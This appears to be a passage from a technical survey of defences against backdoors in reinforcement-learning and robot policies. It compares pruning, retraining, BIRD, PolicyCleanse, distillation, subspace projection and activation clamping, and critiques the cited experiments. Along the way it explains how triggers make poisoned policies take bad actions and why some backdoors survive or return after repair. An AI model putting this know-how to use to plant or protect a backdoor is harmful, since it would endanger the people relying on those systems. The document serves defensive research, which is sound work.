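Guo and colleagues call this defence fine-pruning, which usually means removing the least active neurons and then training the model further. They instead describe removing neurons with large weights, and they mention no further training. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies the usual procedure to models that describe images, trying pruning ratios from 10% to 95% and picking the largest that lowers clean performance by no more than 2.5%. If Guo and colleagues' description is accurate, their test doesn't show how fine-pruning would affect their policies. It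 does complement the experiment on Decision Transformers, which removed the neurons with the smallest weights first and also failed to remove the backdoor.

Their definition of ASR makes the result harder to interpret. It counts any failure to complete the task when the trigger is present as a successful attack, so a policy that pruning has broken also has a high ASR. If pruning removes the backdoor completely but leaves a policy that completes only 60% of its tasks, triggered episodes will still fail 40% of the time, and ASR will be 40%. If clean success falls to 5%, ASR will be 95%.

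An ASR above 90% is therefore good evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the policy still completed most of its tasks without the trigger. It probably did at the lowest pruning levels, since the unpruned models completed about 85% of their tasks. The comparison would be clearer if it included an unpoisoned model started in the same pose, because an unusual pose might itself make the task harder.

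#### Diffusion policies

One of the five models is a diffusion policy, which starts with random numbers and turns them into a sequence of actions by passing them through the same network many times. The written account of the pruning test doesn't specify which model was pruned. Deleting a neuron in a diffusion policy would affect every pass, so errors might build up before the robot moves, though later passes might also correct some of them.

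The nearest comparison is a diffusion model that generates molecules. In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), the training stage of fine-pruning lasted five passes through the clean data. With 10% of the neurons pruned, the attack success rate was still 95%. With 20% pruned, it fell to 67%, and 97% of the molecules generated without the trigger were still valid. The paper concludes that stopping the attack would require removing a large part of the model, which could badly harm its normal output.

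At 20%, most of the backdoor survived and there was little sign of harm. But each molecule counts as either valid or invalid, so this measure tolerates small errors that would matter in a motor command. The same deletions might do more harm in a diffusion policy.

#### A case where pruning helped

*Robot Collapse* (2024) reports that pruning a backdoored vision-language model reduced the attack's success and preserved normal performance. The model interprets images and text for a system that controls a robot arm. Other parts of the system produce the motor commands, so the model probably has a margin like a classifier's. The result therefore fits the earlier findings on classifiers better than those on the Decision Transformer. It also applies only to the basic version of the attack. The stronger versions use models that the defender can reach only through an online service, so the defender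 cannot prune their weights.

#### Deleting one channel at a time

*FlipVLA* found that setting any single neuron in one layer of OpenVLA-OFT, a large policy, to zero barely changed the policy's actions on clean inputs. OpenVLA-OFT passes image features to its language model through three fully connected layers. The experiment set each of the 4,096 channels after the second layer to zero, one at a time, and the average change in the actions was about 0.001 or smaller. The paper treats an average change of 0.05 as a sign of possible damage.

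That is encouraging for pruning, but a defender would have to delete many channels at once. Pruning 1% means deleting 41 channels. If each deletion changes an action by 0.001, the total change could range from about 0.006, if the signs are random, to 0.041, if they all agree. For 20%, or 819 channels, the range is 0.029 to 0.82. These totals are rough because the later layers aren't linear. The experiment also measured action error on clean inputs rather than task success, so it doesn't show how small errors would build up as the robot moves.

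Nearly every channel in the layer looked dispensable when deleted alone, so this test would not single out one that carried a backdoor.

### Pruning while the policy is still learning

Pruning has a much better record when researchers do it during training. A common method is gradual magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights in stages. The share of weights removed by step t is

$$s_t = s_F\left[1-\left(1-\frac{t-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\right)^3\right]$$

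where s_F is the final share, t₀ is the step at which pruning starts and t₁ is the step at which it ends. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, started a fifth of the way through training and stopped at four-fifths. With a final share of 95%, the network has lost 55% of its weights by the time training is 35% complete and 83% by the halfway point. The remaining weights then keep learning until the end.

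Most of their experiments used agents that play Atari games. When the network's layers were three times their usual width, removing 90% or 95% of the weights improved DQN's performance by 33%, and removing 99% did not reduce it. Pruning also helped two offline algorithms that learned from 5% of another agent's recorded experience.

Pruning experiments on soft actor-critic, which outputs continuous actions, covered five simulated robot tasks with ten seeds each. Pruning improved the return on Walker2D and Ant and made no clear difference on the other three.

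Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same method to MetaWorld MT10, a set of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. An unpruned soft actor-critic agent succeeded on 73% of attempts (95% confidence interval 67% to 75%). The success rate was 81% (77% to 83%) when they pruned only the actor and 75% (73% to 78%) when they pruned both the actor and the critic. A defender would prune the actor, so control policies seem to have many weights that can be removed without reducing performance. The pruned actor also had fewer dormant neurons than the unpruned one.

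#### Why a finished policy is different

These results don't show that a defender can prune a finished policy by the same amount, mainly because the pruning took place during training, which repairs the damage. When gradual pruning removes a weight that helped to keep the robot upright, the return falls or the critic's estimates change, and the next updates adjust the remaining weights to compensate. The agent also gathers experience in the states that the altered policy reaches, so it can learn to recover from its new errors. A defender who deletes neurons without further training gets neither benefit. Todorov and colleagues attribute the advantage of gradual pruning to the time it gives the network to adapt.

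Removing weights also does less damage than removing the same fraction of neurons. If a layer of 256 neurons feeds another of the same size, removing 95% of the weights between them leaves each neuron in the second layer with about 13 of its 256 inputs on average, and most of these neurons can still do something useful. Removing 95% of the neurons in a layer leaves only 13 to carry all of the information.

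The network's starting size also matters. Obando-Ceron and colleagues made the networks five times wider for their soft actor-critic experiments on Walker2D and Ant. If the usual hidden layers have 256 neurons, the widened ones have 1,280, and the number of weights between the two layers rises from about 66,000 to 1.6 million. Removing 95% of those leaves about 82,000, still more than the standard network has before pruning. A defender who receives a policy of the standard size doesn't have these extra weights to remove.

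Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested the final pattern of weights separately from the pruning process that produced it. They pruned a DQN agent, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained the network with the pattern fixed. It performed worse than both the gradually pruned network and the unpruned one. A sparse network's good performance therefore doesn't show that its structure would have been sufficient from the start. Todorov and colleagues found that a similar procedure, on a set of grid-world tasks, did little better than training a separate agent for each task.

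The small actors described earlier show the same contrast. Sokar and colleagues deleted dormant neurons from soft actor-critic during training without visible harm, whereas small deletions after training badly damaged some of the actors that Meyes and colleagues tested. The experiments also removed different kinds of neurons, since Sokar and colleagues chose ones that were already nearly inactive.

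Neither study of gradual pruning involved a backdoor, and the method has no obvious way to remove one. It keeps the largest weights, and in a network trained on poisoned data, there is no clear reason for the weights that serve the trigger to be smaller than those that serve the task. A defender with enough clean data could use gradual pruning to train a new policy without the backdoor, but the clean data would keep the backdoor out, and pruning would only make the network smaller.

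## Restoring competence after pruning

Pruning usually reduces a policy's skill somewhat, and the second half of fine-pruning tries to restore it by briefly training the remaining neurons on clean data. A classifier can simply be trained on more labelled images, but for a policy the defender must first choose a training objective.

### Choosing a training target

The simplest method is to train the pruned policy to imitate a reference, with the action error from the scoring methods as the loss. The reference can again be a trusted recording or the policy as the defender received it. Recordings of successful runs contain few of the awkward postures that the pruned policy's errors lead to, but the received policy can supply an action in any state. A defender with a simulator can run the pruned policy, collect these postures, and train it on the actions the received policy would have taken there.

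The drawback of imitating the received policy is that it still contains the backdoor. If all three of a robot's velocities are near their medians, a policy poisoned by BAFFLE may already favor the bad action, and imitation would copy that preference.

The defender could also return to the original offline objective and train the actor against a critic. This is risky if the critic learned from the poisoned data and therefore overvalues the attacker's actions. Training a new critic only on clean data avoids this problem, but ten episodes of 1,000 steps provide only 10,000 steps, compared with one or two million in a D4RL dataset. For behavioural cloning and Decision Transformers, returning to the original objective requires no critic because that objective is already imitation.

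A defender with a simulator can also resume ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves the return directly and teaches the pruned policy to recover from its own mistakes. But the trigger never appears in a clean simulator, so the reward does not discourage the attacker's behaviour.

### How much data, and which layers

Ten full Half-Cheetah episodes contain 10,000 steps, or 60,000 motor commands, while the usual actor has about 72,000 weights. Training could therefore fit the recorded actions very closely and still make the policy worse in states outside the recordings. To check for this, the defender should hold back some whole episodes from training. Random steps would be a weaker test because each one closely resembles neighbouring steps in the training set.

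Tests on classifiers suggest that the amount of clean data needed depends on how varied the task is. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, repaired backdoored image classifiers by retraining them on different amounts of clean data. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, average accuracy was 93.9% with 5% of the original training set, almost the same as before the repair, but 70.2% with 1%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same reduction in data lowered accuracy only from 92.2% to 90.6%.

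The defender also has to choose which weights may change. If pruning removed neurons from the last hidden layer, retraining only the output layer takes the least compute. Before the tanh function, each motor command is a weighted sum of at most 256 activations plus a bias, so 10,000 steps are more than enough to fit it by least squares. However, the output layer can't recover information that only the deleted neurons carried. Training the earlier layers can recover it, but also gives the policy more freedom to overfit. In either case, the training code has to hold the deleted neurons at zero, or gradient updates may make them active again.

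### How training can bring the trigger back

Clean data only include examples of how the network should act when the trigger is absent. Suppose ten neurons each feed a knee motor with a weight of 0.1, and the attacker wants the motor to receive the maximum command of 1. The table shows the motor's input before tanh and the final command when the trigger is present.

| Stage | Input on a clean state | Input with the trigger | Command with the trigger |
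|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.964 |
| Five neurons deleted | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.762 |
| Remaining weights doubled | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.964 |
| Bias raised by 0.25 instead | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.848 |

Deleting five neurons stops the attack if the tolerance is 0.05, but it also halves the clean input. Recovery training can correct that by doubling the remaining weights, which fully restores the attack, or by raising the bias, which doesn't. Both corrections work equally well on this one clean state. Over a whole gait, however, the neurons' activations vary and a bias can't reproduce that variation, so training will tend to increase the weights.

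Iwahana and colleagues measured this effect in classifiers. They estimated how the trigger shifts each neuron in the last hidden layer, used this to choose which neurons to prune, and then trained the network for 50 passes through the clean data. BadNets, one of the six attacks they tested, stamps a fixed picture onto the image. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Test | Before | After pruning | After pruning and training |
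|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100.0 | 37.7 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, average of six attacks | 99.7 | 46.0 | 47.9 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 100.0 | 0.3 | 98.8 |
| GTSRB, average of six attacks | 99.0 | 35.0 | 58.7 |
| TinyImageNet, BadNets | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TinyImageNet, average of six attacks | 99.8 | 16.8 | 0.2 |

On CIFAR-10, pruning lowered accuracy under the BadNets attack from 93.8% to 88.9%. Training then raised it to 93.7% but also restored the backdoor. The GTSRB result is more worrying, because pruning had removed the backdoor almost completely before training restored it.

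Across the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, training after pruning raised the attack success rate by more than five points in six cases, lowered it by more than five points in six, and made little difference in the other six. On TinyImageNet, it removed nearly all the attack success that remained after pruning. Clean accuracy doesn't distinguish these outcomes, so a defender who sees a policy's clean return improve can't tell from that how the attack success rate has changed.

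Iwahana and colleagues repair the network by training it against an estimate of the trigger's effect. For each class, they compute the smallest shift in the last hidden layer that would make the network assign every clean image to that class. An unusually small shift identifies the attacker's class, and they train the network to classify images correctly with that shift added. Average attack success fell to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and to 0.4% on TinyImageNet, where accuracy dropped by about three points.

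A policy with continuous actions has no short list of classes to search for the attacker's target action. A defender could try only extreme actions, which for Half-Cheetah's six motors means 64 combinations of maximum and minimum, but this would miss a target in the middle of the range. BAFFLE has no fixed target.

### BIRD

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is a repair method designed for reinforcement learning policies. It assumes the defender has the policy, its value function (a critic) and a clean environment to run it in, but doesn't know the trigger or the target action and lacks the resources to train a new policy. The method recovers a likely trigger, checks whether the policy has a backdoor, and then removes any backdoor it finds.

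#### Recovering a likely trigger

In the attacks that Chen and colleagues studied, the attacker pays the agent a very high reward for taking the bad action when the trigger is present. The value function learns from those rewards, so it gives high estimates for triggered states. BIRD searches for a change to the observation, Δ, that raises these estimates:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s+\Delta)\,Q(s+\Delta,a)\Big] - \lambda_1 \lVert \Delta \rVert_1 - \lambda_2 R(\Delta)$$

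The λ₁ term penalises large changes. R adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so the λ₂ term penalises scattered ones, because known attacks of this kind use compact patches. (The paper prints plus signs before the penalties, but a maximisation needs minus signs unless the λ values are negative.)

BIRD draws Δ from a probability distribution and adjusts the distribution by trial and error, which gives less noisy results than adjusting Δ directly. It uses the value network only to score each attempt, because following the network's gradient could produce a change that raises the estimated value without affecting the agent's actions. A more general version lets Δ differ from state to state.

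To check for a backdoor, the defender adds Δ to every observation and measures the real return. The return should collapse if the policy is backdoored, and otherwise rise or stay the same. BIRD divides the change in return by the largest difference possible in that environment and reports a backdoor if the result is −0.9 or lower.

Chen and colleagues tested this on five backdoored and five clean policies per scenario. The F1 score was 1.000 for one of the StarCraft attacks, 0.909 for the Atari game Qbert and 0.667 for a contest between two simulated humanoids. A score of 0.667 would result from finding three of the five backdoored policies and wrongly flagging one clean one. Detecting backdoored policies by the size of Δ, as methods for image classifiers do, gave scores of 0.347, 0.571 and 0.263 respectively, even with the threshold tuned for the best result.

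#### Resetting neurons

Chen and colleagues first tried retraining the policy on the true reward with Δ present. The policy learned to ignore Δ but usually still responded to the real trigger, because Δ was not similar enough to it. Clean performance often fell as well.

They then compared the neurons that the recovered and real triggers activated most strongly, and found a large proportion in common. This suggests that a rough copy of the trigger can still locate the backdoor. The ranking weakens this evidence because it uses activation rather than how much the trigger changes it, so neurons that are highly active on every input also count as shared. Comparing the top-ranked neurons with those most active on clean states would show how much of the overlap comes from the triggers.

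BIRD therefore selects the 10 to 30 neurons most active under Δ and re-initialises them before retraining. Chen and colleagues set the selected neurons' values to zero, which at first is the same as pruning, but the neurons remain in the network and may learn a new role. Whether they can depends on which weights start at zero. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are all zero, it outputs zero and standard software passes no gradient back to it, so its output stays zero. If only its outgoing weights are zero, training can give it a new role.

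During retraining, the policy plays in an environment where Δ appears periodically, and a standard algorithm, PPO, maximises the true reward. To protect normal skill, BIRD limits the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the retrained and original policies on clean states. Chen and colleagues justify the limit with the inequality

$$|\eta(\pi_\phi) - \eta(\pi')| \le C \max_{s} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(s)\,\Vert\,\pi'(s)\big)$$

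where η is the expected return, π′ the backdoored policy, π_φ the retrained one and C a constant.

For small changes to the policy, this inequality can't hold in general with a fixed C. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns 0, and the policy picks each half the time. Raising the probability of the good action to 0.51 changes the return by 0.01 and gives a KL divergence of about 0.0002, so C must be at least 50. Raising it to only 0.501 requires a C of about 500. A bound using the square root of the KL divergence does hold. Limiting the KL divergence is still a sensible way to keep the policy close to its old behaviour, but a tiny divergence protects the return less than the inequality implies.

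#### Results

The experiments covered ten environments and three attacks. TrojDRL adds a patch to the screen in six Atari games, and MARNet attacks teams of agents in StarCraft. BackdooRL attacks simulated robots that compete in pairs, and its trigger is a sequence of movements by the opponent. The table shows average performance over five backdoored policies, without a trigger and with the real trigger in every state. The Atari figures are scores and the rest are win rates.

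| Task | As received | After fine-tuning | After BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 / 8 | 317 / 11 | 320 / 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 / 19 | 614 / 21 | 529 / 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 / 150 | 13,151 / 173 | 13,389 / 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 / 146 | 1,785 / 159 | 1,741 / 1,686 |
| StarCraft, QMIX agents | 74.4% / 6.5% | 73.6% / 6.7% | 70.2% / 70.9% |
| StarCraft, COMA agents | 93.0% / 1.3% | 90.5% / 5.3% | 89.2% / 90.7% |
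| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% / 16.5% | 53.5% / 18.4% | 48.2% / 46.7% |
| Sumo-Humans | 28.9% / 11.2% | 30.1% / 12.5% | 27.2% / 25.1% |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 49.7% / 22.5% | 50.6% / 21.5% | 44.2% / 43.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning in the clean environment left the backdoors almost untouched, while BIRD removed most of their effect in every case. After BIRD, policies that output continuous motor commands, used in the last three tasks, lost between 6% and 11% of their original win rate. The average loss on the six tasks with discrete actions was about 2.5%, although the loss on Space Invaders was 13%.

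The other baseline was Provable Defense, which projects each observation onto patterns seen in clean play. On Breakout it raised the triggered score to 140 but lowered the clean score to 142. Fine-pruning was not a baseline. Chen and colleagues suggest combining neuron pruning with BIRD in future work.

BIRD's ablation study is the best evidence that disabling neurons before retraining helps repair policies. On Qbert, retraining with Δ left the triggered score at zero without this step, but the score reached 12,694 with it. The win rate was 6.7% without the step and 90.7% with it for the COMA agents, and 29.5% and 46.7% for You-Shall-Not-Pass. The study didn't compare the chosen neurons with randomly chosen ones, so some of the benefit could come from disrupting the network in general. BIRD also held up when an attacker penalised large weights to keep activations from standing out. On Space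 Invaders, the repair raised the triggered score from 170 to 512 and lowered the clean score only from 582 to 563.

#### Where BIRD fails

Vyas, Caron and colleagues tested BIRD on the backdoor they had inserted by editing a finished policy's weights. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the policy's return after BIRD was −19.9, compared with 20.0 when the backdoor had been planted during training. BIRD probably failed because it relies on a value function trained on the attacker's rewards. Editing the policy afterwards doesn't change the value function, which therefore contains no trace of the backdoor for BIRD to find.

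The same weakness would affect many of the policies discussed here, because BIRD needs a critic and neither Decision Transformers nor policies trained by behavioural cloning have one. BAFFLE's inflated rewards match what BIRD looks for, but BIRD can search for the trigger only if the critic comes with the policy. The search would also need changes for sensor readings, because its penalty on scattered changes is meaningless without neighbouring pixels. BAFFLE overwrites three readings with fixed values, which alters each state by a different amount, so only the version of BIRD with a state-dependent Δ can represent its trigger.

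### Training without pruning

Dai and colleagues further trained a backdoored Decision Transformer for Half-Cheetah on ten clean trajectories, without pruning it. After 10,000 training steps, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero. None of their pruning settings had lowered the ASR as much, even when they used the trigger itself to choose which neurons to prune.

Pruning may still be necessary despite the low attack success rate (ASR) after this repair, because the trigger still shifted the policy's outputs towards the target action. Measuring the return while the trigger stays on for several steps would show whether this shift still makes the robot fail.

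In Chen and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning had almost no effect. They measured return under the trigger, so a policy that still performed badly when triggered would not count as repaired. The backdoors were also added at different stages. TrojDRL and BackdooRL add theirs during training, whereas Dai and colleagues modify a finished model, and a backdoor added late may be easier to train away. In Liu and colleagues' tests on classifiers, further training without pruning also left two of the three attacks largely or partly working.

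These results don't establish what pruning contributes when the defender has only clean episodes. BIRD's reset helped, but it used a recovered trigger to choose which neurons to reset. A test of ordinary fine-pruning would train two copies of the same backdoored policy, one pruned and one not, on the same clean episodes for the same number of steps.

### Unlearning a recovered trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues) repairs policies without removing or resetting any neurons. It addresses the same kind of attack as BackdooRL, in which an opponent's movements make the victim fall or lose. The defender can run the victim against a chosen opponent but doesn't have the victim's value function.

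PolicyCleanse trains that opponent to find the trigger. The opponent acts for 10 steps against humanoids or 40 against ant-like robots, then stands still for 50 steps while the defender measures the victim's reward. The opponent's reward increases as the victim's decreases. The pause gives a backdoored agent time to fail, and the agent keeps failing even when the opponent does nothing. The search depends on the starting conditions, so the defender repeats it with different random seeds. In tests on 50 agents, three seeds were enough to find every backdoor.

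The repair, which the paper calls unlearning, has two steps:

1. Take the recorded episodes in which the recovered trigger made the victim fail, and replace its actions with ones that earn more reward. The defender finds these by further optimisation, or copies them from a benign agent if one is available.
2. Train the victim by behavioural cloning on a mixture of the corrected episodes and ordinary ones.

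The ant task used 10,000 ordinary episodes, and each of the other tasks used 100,000, far more than the ten trajectories in the Decision Transformer test. Results on the humanoid tasks were best with about 1,500 triggered episodes, while performance on the ant task declined with more than 1,000.

In every game, PolicyCleanse had a win rate at least 3% higher than its only baseline, the fine-tuning method from the BackdooRL paper, so there is no comparison with pruning here either. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning clearly improved the triggered win rate on You-Shall-Not-Pass and the ant version of Run-To-Goal, but Chen and colleagues saw almost no change in those games. The procedures may differ, since Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as tuning in the clean environment.

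### Self-distillation from paired observations

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *TMT*, the study of run-time detection in large robot policies, also proposes a repair that uses distillation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the backdoored policy, and the student starts from the same weights.

The method needs two versions of each situation, one with the trigger and one without. At every step, the teacher chooses its actions from the clean observation, and the program carries out those actions in both versions, so the two robots keep moving together. The student then learns to take the teacher's clean action in both cases:

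$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi_\psi(o) - \pi(o)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde{o}) - \pi(o)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here o is the clean observation, õ the triggered one, π the teacher and π_ψ the student. The written instruction is omitted because it is the same in all three terms. The loss on clean observations preserves existing skill, and the loss on triggered ones breaks the link between trigger and behaviour. Training does not require a clean reference policy.

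The table gives success rates on LIBERO-10, ten long tasks for a simulated robot arm.

| Attack and its effect | Clean, before → after | Triggered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, disrupts the task | 94.0% → 91.8% | 0.0% → 92.2% |
| GoBA, redirects the arm to another object | 95.0% → 94.6% | 0.4% → 94.8% |
| DropVLA, opens the gripper | 94.0% → 94.4% | 0.0% → 95.5% |

*TMT* describes these results as preliminary and does not compare the repair with pruning. The larger limitation is that the defender must already be able to produce the trigger. GoBA's trigger is a physical object, so the defender has to set up two otherwise identical scenes, one with the object and one without it.

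Making pairs would be much easier for a small policy that reads sensors. BAFFLE's trigger changes the readings but not the robot's state, so the defender could insert a suspected trigger into recorded clean states without needing a second environment. But if the suspected trigger is only a rough copy, training on it may fail as Chen and colleagues observed, with the policy learning to stop responding to the copy while still responding to the original.

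## Correcting activations at run time instead of deleting neurons

Pruning and retraining permanently change a policy's weights. A defender can instead leave the weights unchanged and, at each step, correct the observation before it enters the network or the activations inside it, so that they resemble those from clean episodes.

### Projecting the observation onto clean directions

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, put a filter between the environment and the policy. Clean observations don't vary freely, because some readings move together and others never change. The filter keeps the directions in which clean states vary and removes everything else:

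1. Run the policy for n clean episodes and take one state, s_j, from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these states, which records how each pair of readings varies together.
3. Split the matrix into eigenvectors û_i, which are perpendicular directions, and eigenvalues λ̂_i, which give the variance of clean states along each one.
4. Keep the d directions with the largest eigenvalues. These span the "safe subspace".
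5. At every step, give the policy the projection of the observation onto that subspace.

In symbols,

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j s_j^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \hat\lambda_i\, \hat u_i \hat u_i^\top, \qquad \mathrm{Proj}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \hat u_i \hat u_i^\top s$$

where D is the number of readings. The formula assumes that clean states average zero. If they don't, the defender subtracts the average first and adds it back afterwards.

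Suppose two readings are always equal in clean states, so the only safe direction is the diagonal. If a trigger changes (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, −0.5), the projection returns (0.5, 0.5), which removes the trigger's effect. If it changes (0.5, 0.5) to (2.0, 0.5), the projection returns (1.25, 1.25), which looks like a clean state but isn't the true one. Zhao and colleagues' trigger resembles the second case because it raises one reading without changing the readings that usually move with it.

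#### The guarantee

Bharti and colleagues assume that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, as in the first case. They also assume that the policy's action probabilities change by at most L times the change in state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. With enough clean samples, the following then holds with high probability:

$$V^{*} - V_{\text{proj}} \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} + \varepsilon$$

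V* is the best possible discounted return without a trigger, and V_proj is the return of the filtered policy while the attacker is using the trigger. The first term is the return lost by discarding part of every clean state. The second, ε, comes from estimating the directions from a limited sample. The trigger adds no further term because the projection cancels it exactly.

The bound is tight only if the discarded directions hardly vary. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the factor in front of the square root is 10,000 and the maximum return is 100. To keep the first term below 10, the total variance of the discarded directions must be below 0.000001. The bound also requires many samples. Bharti and colleagues show that the number grows as D/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which is 17 million for 17 readings and ε = 10, ignoring constants.

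The theorem covers policies with a finite set of actions. It doesn't directly apply to a policy that outputs one exact motor command, because even a tiny change in the command moves all the probability to a different action, and no finite L allows that.

#### The Atari tests

In practice the filter needed far fewer samples. Bharti and colleagues first tested it on a version of the game Boxing in which the policy reads 32 numbers from the console's memory. One of these numbers is always zero in normal play, and the trigger set it to 255. Clean states therefore had no variance in the trigger direction. With 24 directions kept and no more than 24 sampled states, the filter restored the policy's clean performance when the trigger was present.

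The second test used Breakout, where each observation is a stack of four images with 28,224 pixels in total and the trigger was a small square in a corner. The filter kept about 20,000 directions and again restored clean performance, using tens of thousands of samples. In both games, keeping too few or too many directions lowered the score. Each data point averages only four trials of five episodes. When Chen and colleagues used the same defence as a baseline for BIRD, the defence more than halved the clean Breakout score.

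### Where projection fails

Dai and colleagues applied the filter to their backdoored Decision Transformers for Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D. Before the defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.000 and benign task performance (BTP) was between 0.799 and 0.916. The table gives ASR followed by BTP after the defence, averaged over the three robots.

| Clean trajectories used | 5 directions kept | 8 directions kept | 10 directions kept |
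|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000 / 0.011 | 0.000 / 0.050 | 0.093 / 0.124 |
| 50 | 0.000 / 0.011 | 0.000 / 0.039 | 0.167 / 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.000 / 0.017 | 0.000 / 0.083 | 0.188 / 0.161 |
| All | 0.000 / 0.016 | 0.000 / 0.010 | 0.333 / 0.049 |

The filter stopped most attacks, but the robots could no longer do their tasks. More clean data didn't help, so poor estimates of the directions are unlikely to be the cause. Hopper has only 11 readings and the other two robots have 17, so the filter can remove few directions without losing ones the robots need. Even when it kept ten directions, and so removed only one of Hopper's, the best average BTP was 0.161. Because that is an average over three robots, Hopper's own BTP was at most 0.483.

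Dai and colleagues suggest that the projection discarded features the policy needed. The filter ranks directions by how much they vary, but a direction that varies little can still matter to the policy. A hopping robot's lean may vary by a tenth of a radian while its joint speeds vary by several units, so without rescaling, the filter would drop the lean first. If it also dropped the height and angle readings that carry Dai and colleagues' trigger, it would remove both the trigger and the information the robot needs to balance.

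The low ASR is weak evidence because a policy fed distorted states may miss the target action by acting at random. The 0.333 in the last row is the average expected if one robot's backdoor survived completely and the backdoors in the other two disappeared.

The filter can fail even when a policy has many spare directions. In Vyas and colleagues' Breakout test, it missed a trigger that was a missing brick. Clean play opens gaps all over the wall, so the directions needed to draw a gap are probably all in the safe subspace. Vyas and colleagues tried keeping up to 28,000 directions and saw only a slight improvement above 25,000. The filter also took several days to run, longer than training the agent. Run time would not be a problem for a robot with 17 readings, whose covariance matrix has 289 entries instead of about 800 million.

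Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) report in *ORAN-DEFEND* that other triggers chosen to overlap with clean variation also survived projection, in a policy that manages a mobile phone network. When the trigger lay wholly outside the safe subspace, the filter recovered all the lost return for each of four attacks. When it lay partly inside, the filter recovered at most 22.1% for three of the four.

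For those cases, Uddin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Because it learned only from clean data, its reconstructions tend to look clean, and it recovered 94% to 100% of the return. But the policy chooses between two actions, one of which is always wrong, so a filter could destroy nearly all the information in an observation and still score perfectly. The autoencoder's mean squared error was 0.124 on readings with a variance of 1, so a typical reading was off by about a third of a standard deviation, which might be too much for a balancing robot.

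The recordings must be clean. In their tests, when 10% of the data used to estimate the subspace contained the trigger, recovery for one attack fell from 99.9% to zero, because the filter treated the trigger's direction as safe.

### The same projection inside the network

A robot's observation has few spare directions, but a hidden layer with 256 neurons may have many. The defender records the layer's activations h in clean episodes, computes their mean μ and keeps the d leading directions as the columns of a matrix U. At run time the program replaces h with

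$$\hat h = \mu + U U^\top (h - \mu)$$

If this is the last hidden layer and W_k holds the weights from it to motor k, the average squared shift in that motor's input on clean data is

$$\sum_{i=d+1}^{256} \lambda_i\,(W_k u_i)^2$$

where u_i is a discarded direction and λ_i its variance. Discarding a direction with a variance of 0.01 and an output weight of 0.3 typically shifts the input by 0.03. Replacing a neuron with its mean causes a shift of the same kind, with the neuron's own axis as the discarded direction. Projection can also discard combinations. If two neurons are both active in normal running but never at the same moment, it can suppress part of a trigger that switches on both, while pruning would have to delete a useful neuron.

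The defender has to apply the projection after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, each of the 256 first-layer neurons holds a weighted sum of the 17 readings, so for any state the sums lie in a space of at most 17 dimensions. If clean states vary in all 17 directions, their sums already span that space, and no trigger can produce sums outside it. The ReLU bends the space and a second layer bends it further, so the second layer is the more promising place to apply the projection.

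Weights with a large effect on the motors limit what projection can do. Only six combinations of the last layer's activations determine Half-Cheetah's six commands, and those combinations vary constantly as the robot runs. A trigger that changes the activations in the same way as an ordinary hard push of the leg would pass through the projection unchanged.

### Clamping each neuron to its clean range

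Clamping is a simpler correction that handles each neuron separately. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, developed it for text classifiers after observing that a trigger pushes some neurons well outside their usual range of activations and hardly affects others. Each neuron k gets a lower and an upper limit, and the program pulls any activation outside them back to the nearest one:

$$\tilde h_k = \max\big(\min(h_k,\ z_k^{\text{up}}),\ z_k^{\text{low}}\big)$$

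Yi and colleagues look for the narrowest limits that keep the classifier accurate, allowing a drop of about 3%. They start with limits so wide that nothing changes, then use clean data to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N|Y|}\sum_{x}\sum_{c}\big[\bar g_c(x) - g_c(x)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_l \lVert z_l^{\text{up}} - z_l^{\text{low}} \rVert_2$$

where g_c(x) is the original score for class c, ḡ_c(x) is the score with clamping, |Y| is the number of classes and l runs over the layers. The first part keeps the outputs close to the original ones and the second narrows the limits. No labels enter the formula, so a defender can put a policy's motor commands in place of the class scores. Only the stopping rule needs replacing, with a limit on action error or lost return.

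Suppose a neuron never exceeds 1.2 on clean data and has a weight of 0.5 to the knee motor. If the trigger drives it to 6.0, it adds 3.0 to the motor's input. Clamping the neuron at 1.2 reduces this to 0.6. If the other neurons contribute 0.3, the knee command after tanh is 0.997 with no defence, 0.716 with clamping and 0.291 with the neuron deleted. Clamping removes less of the attack than deletion, but it leaves the neuron's contribution intact on clean steps.

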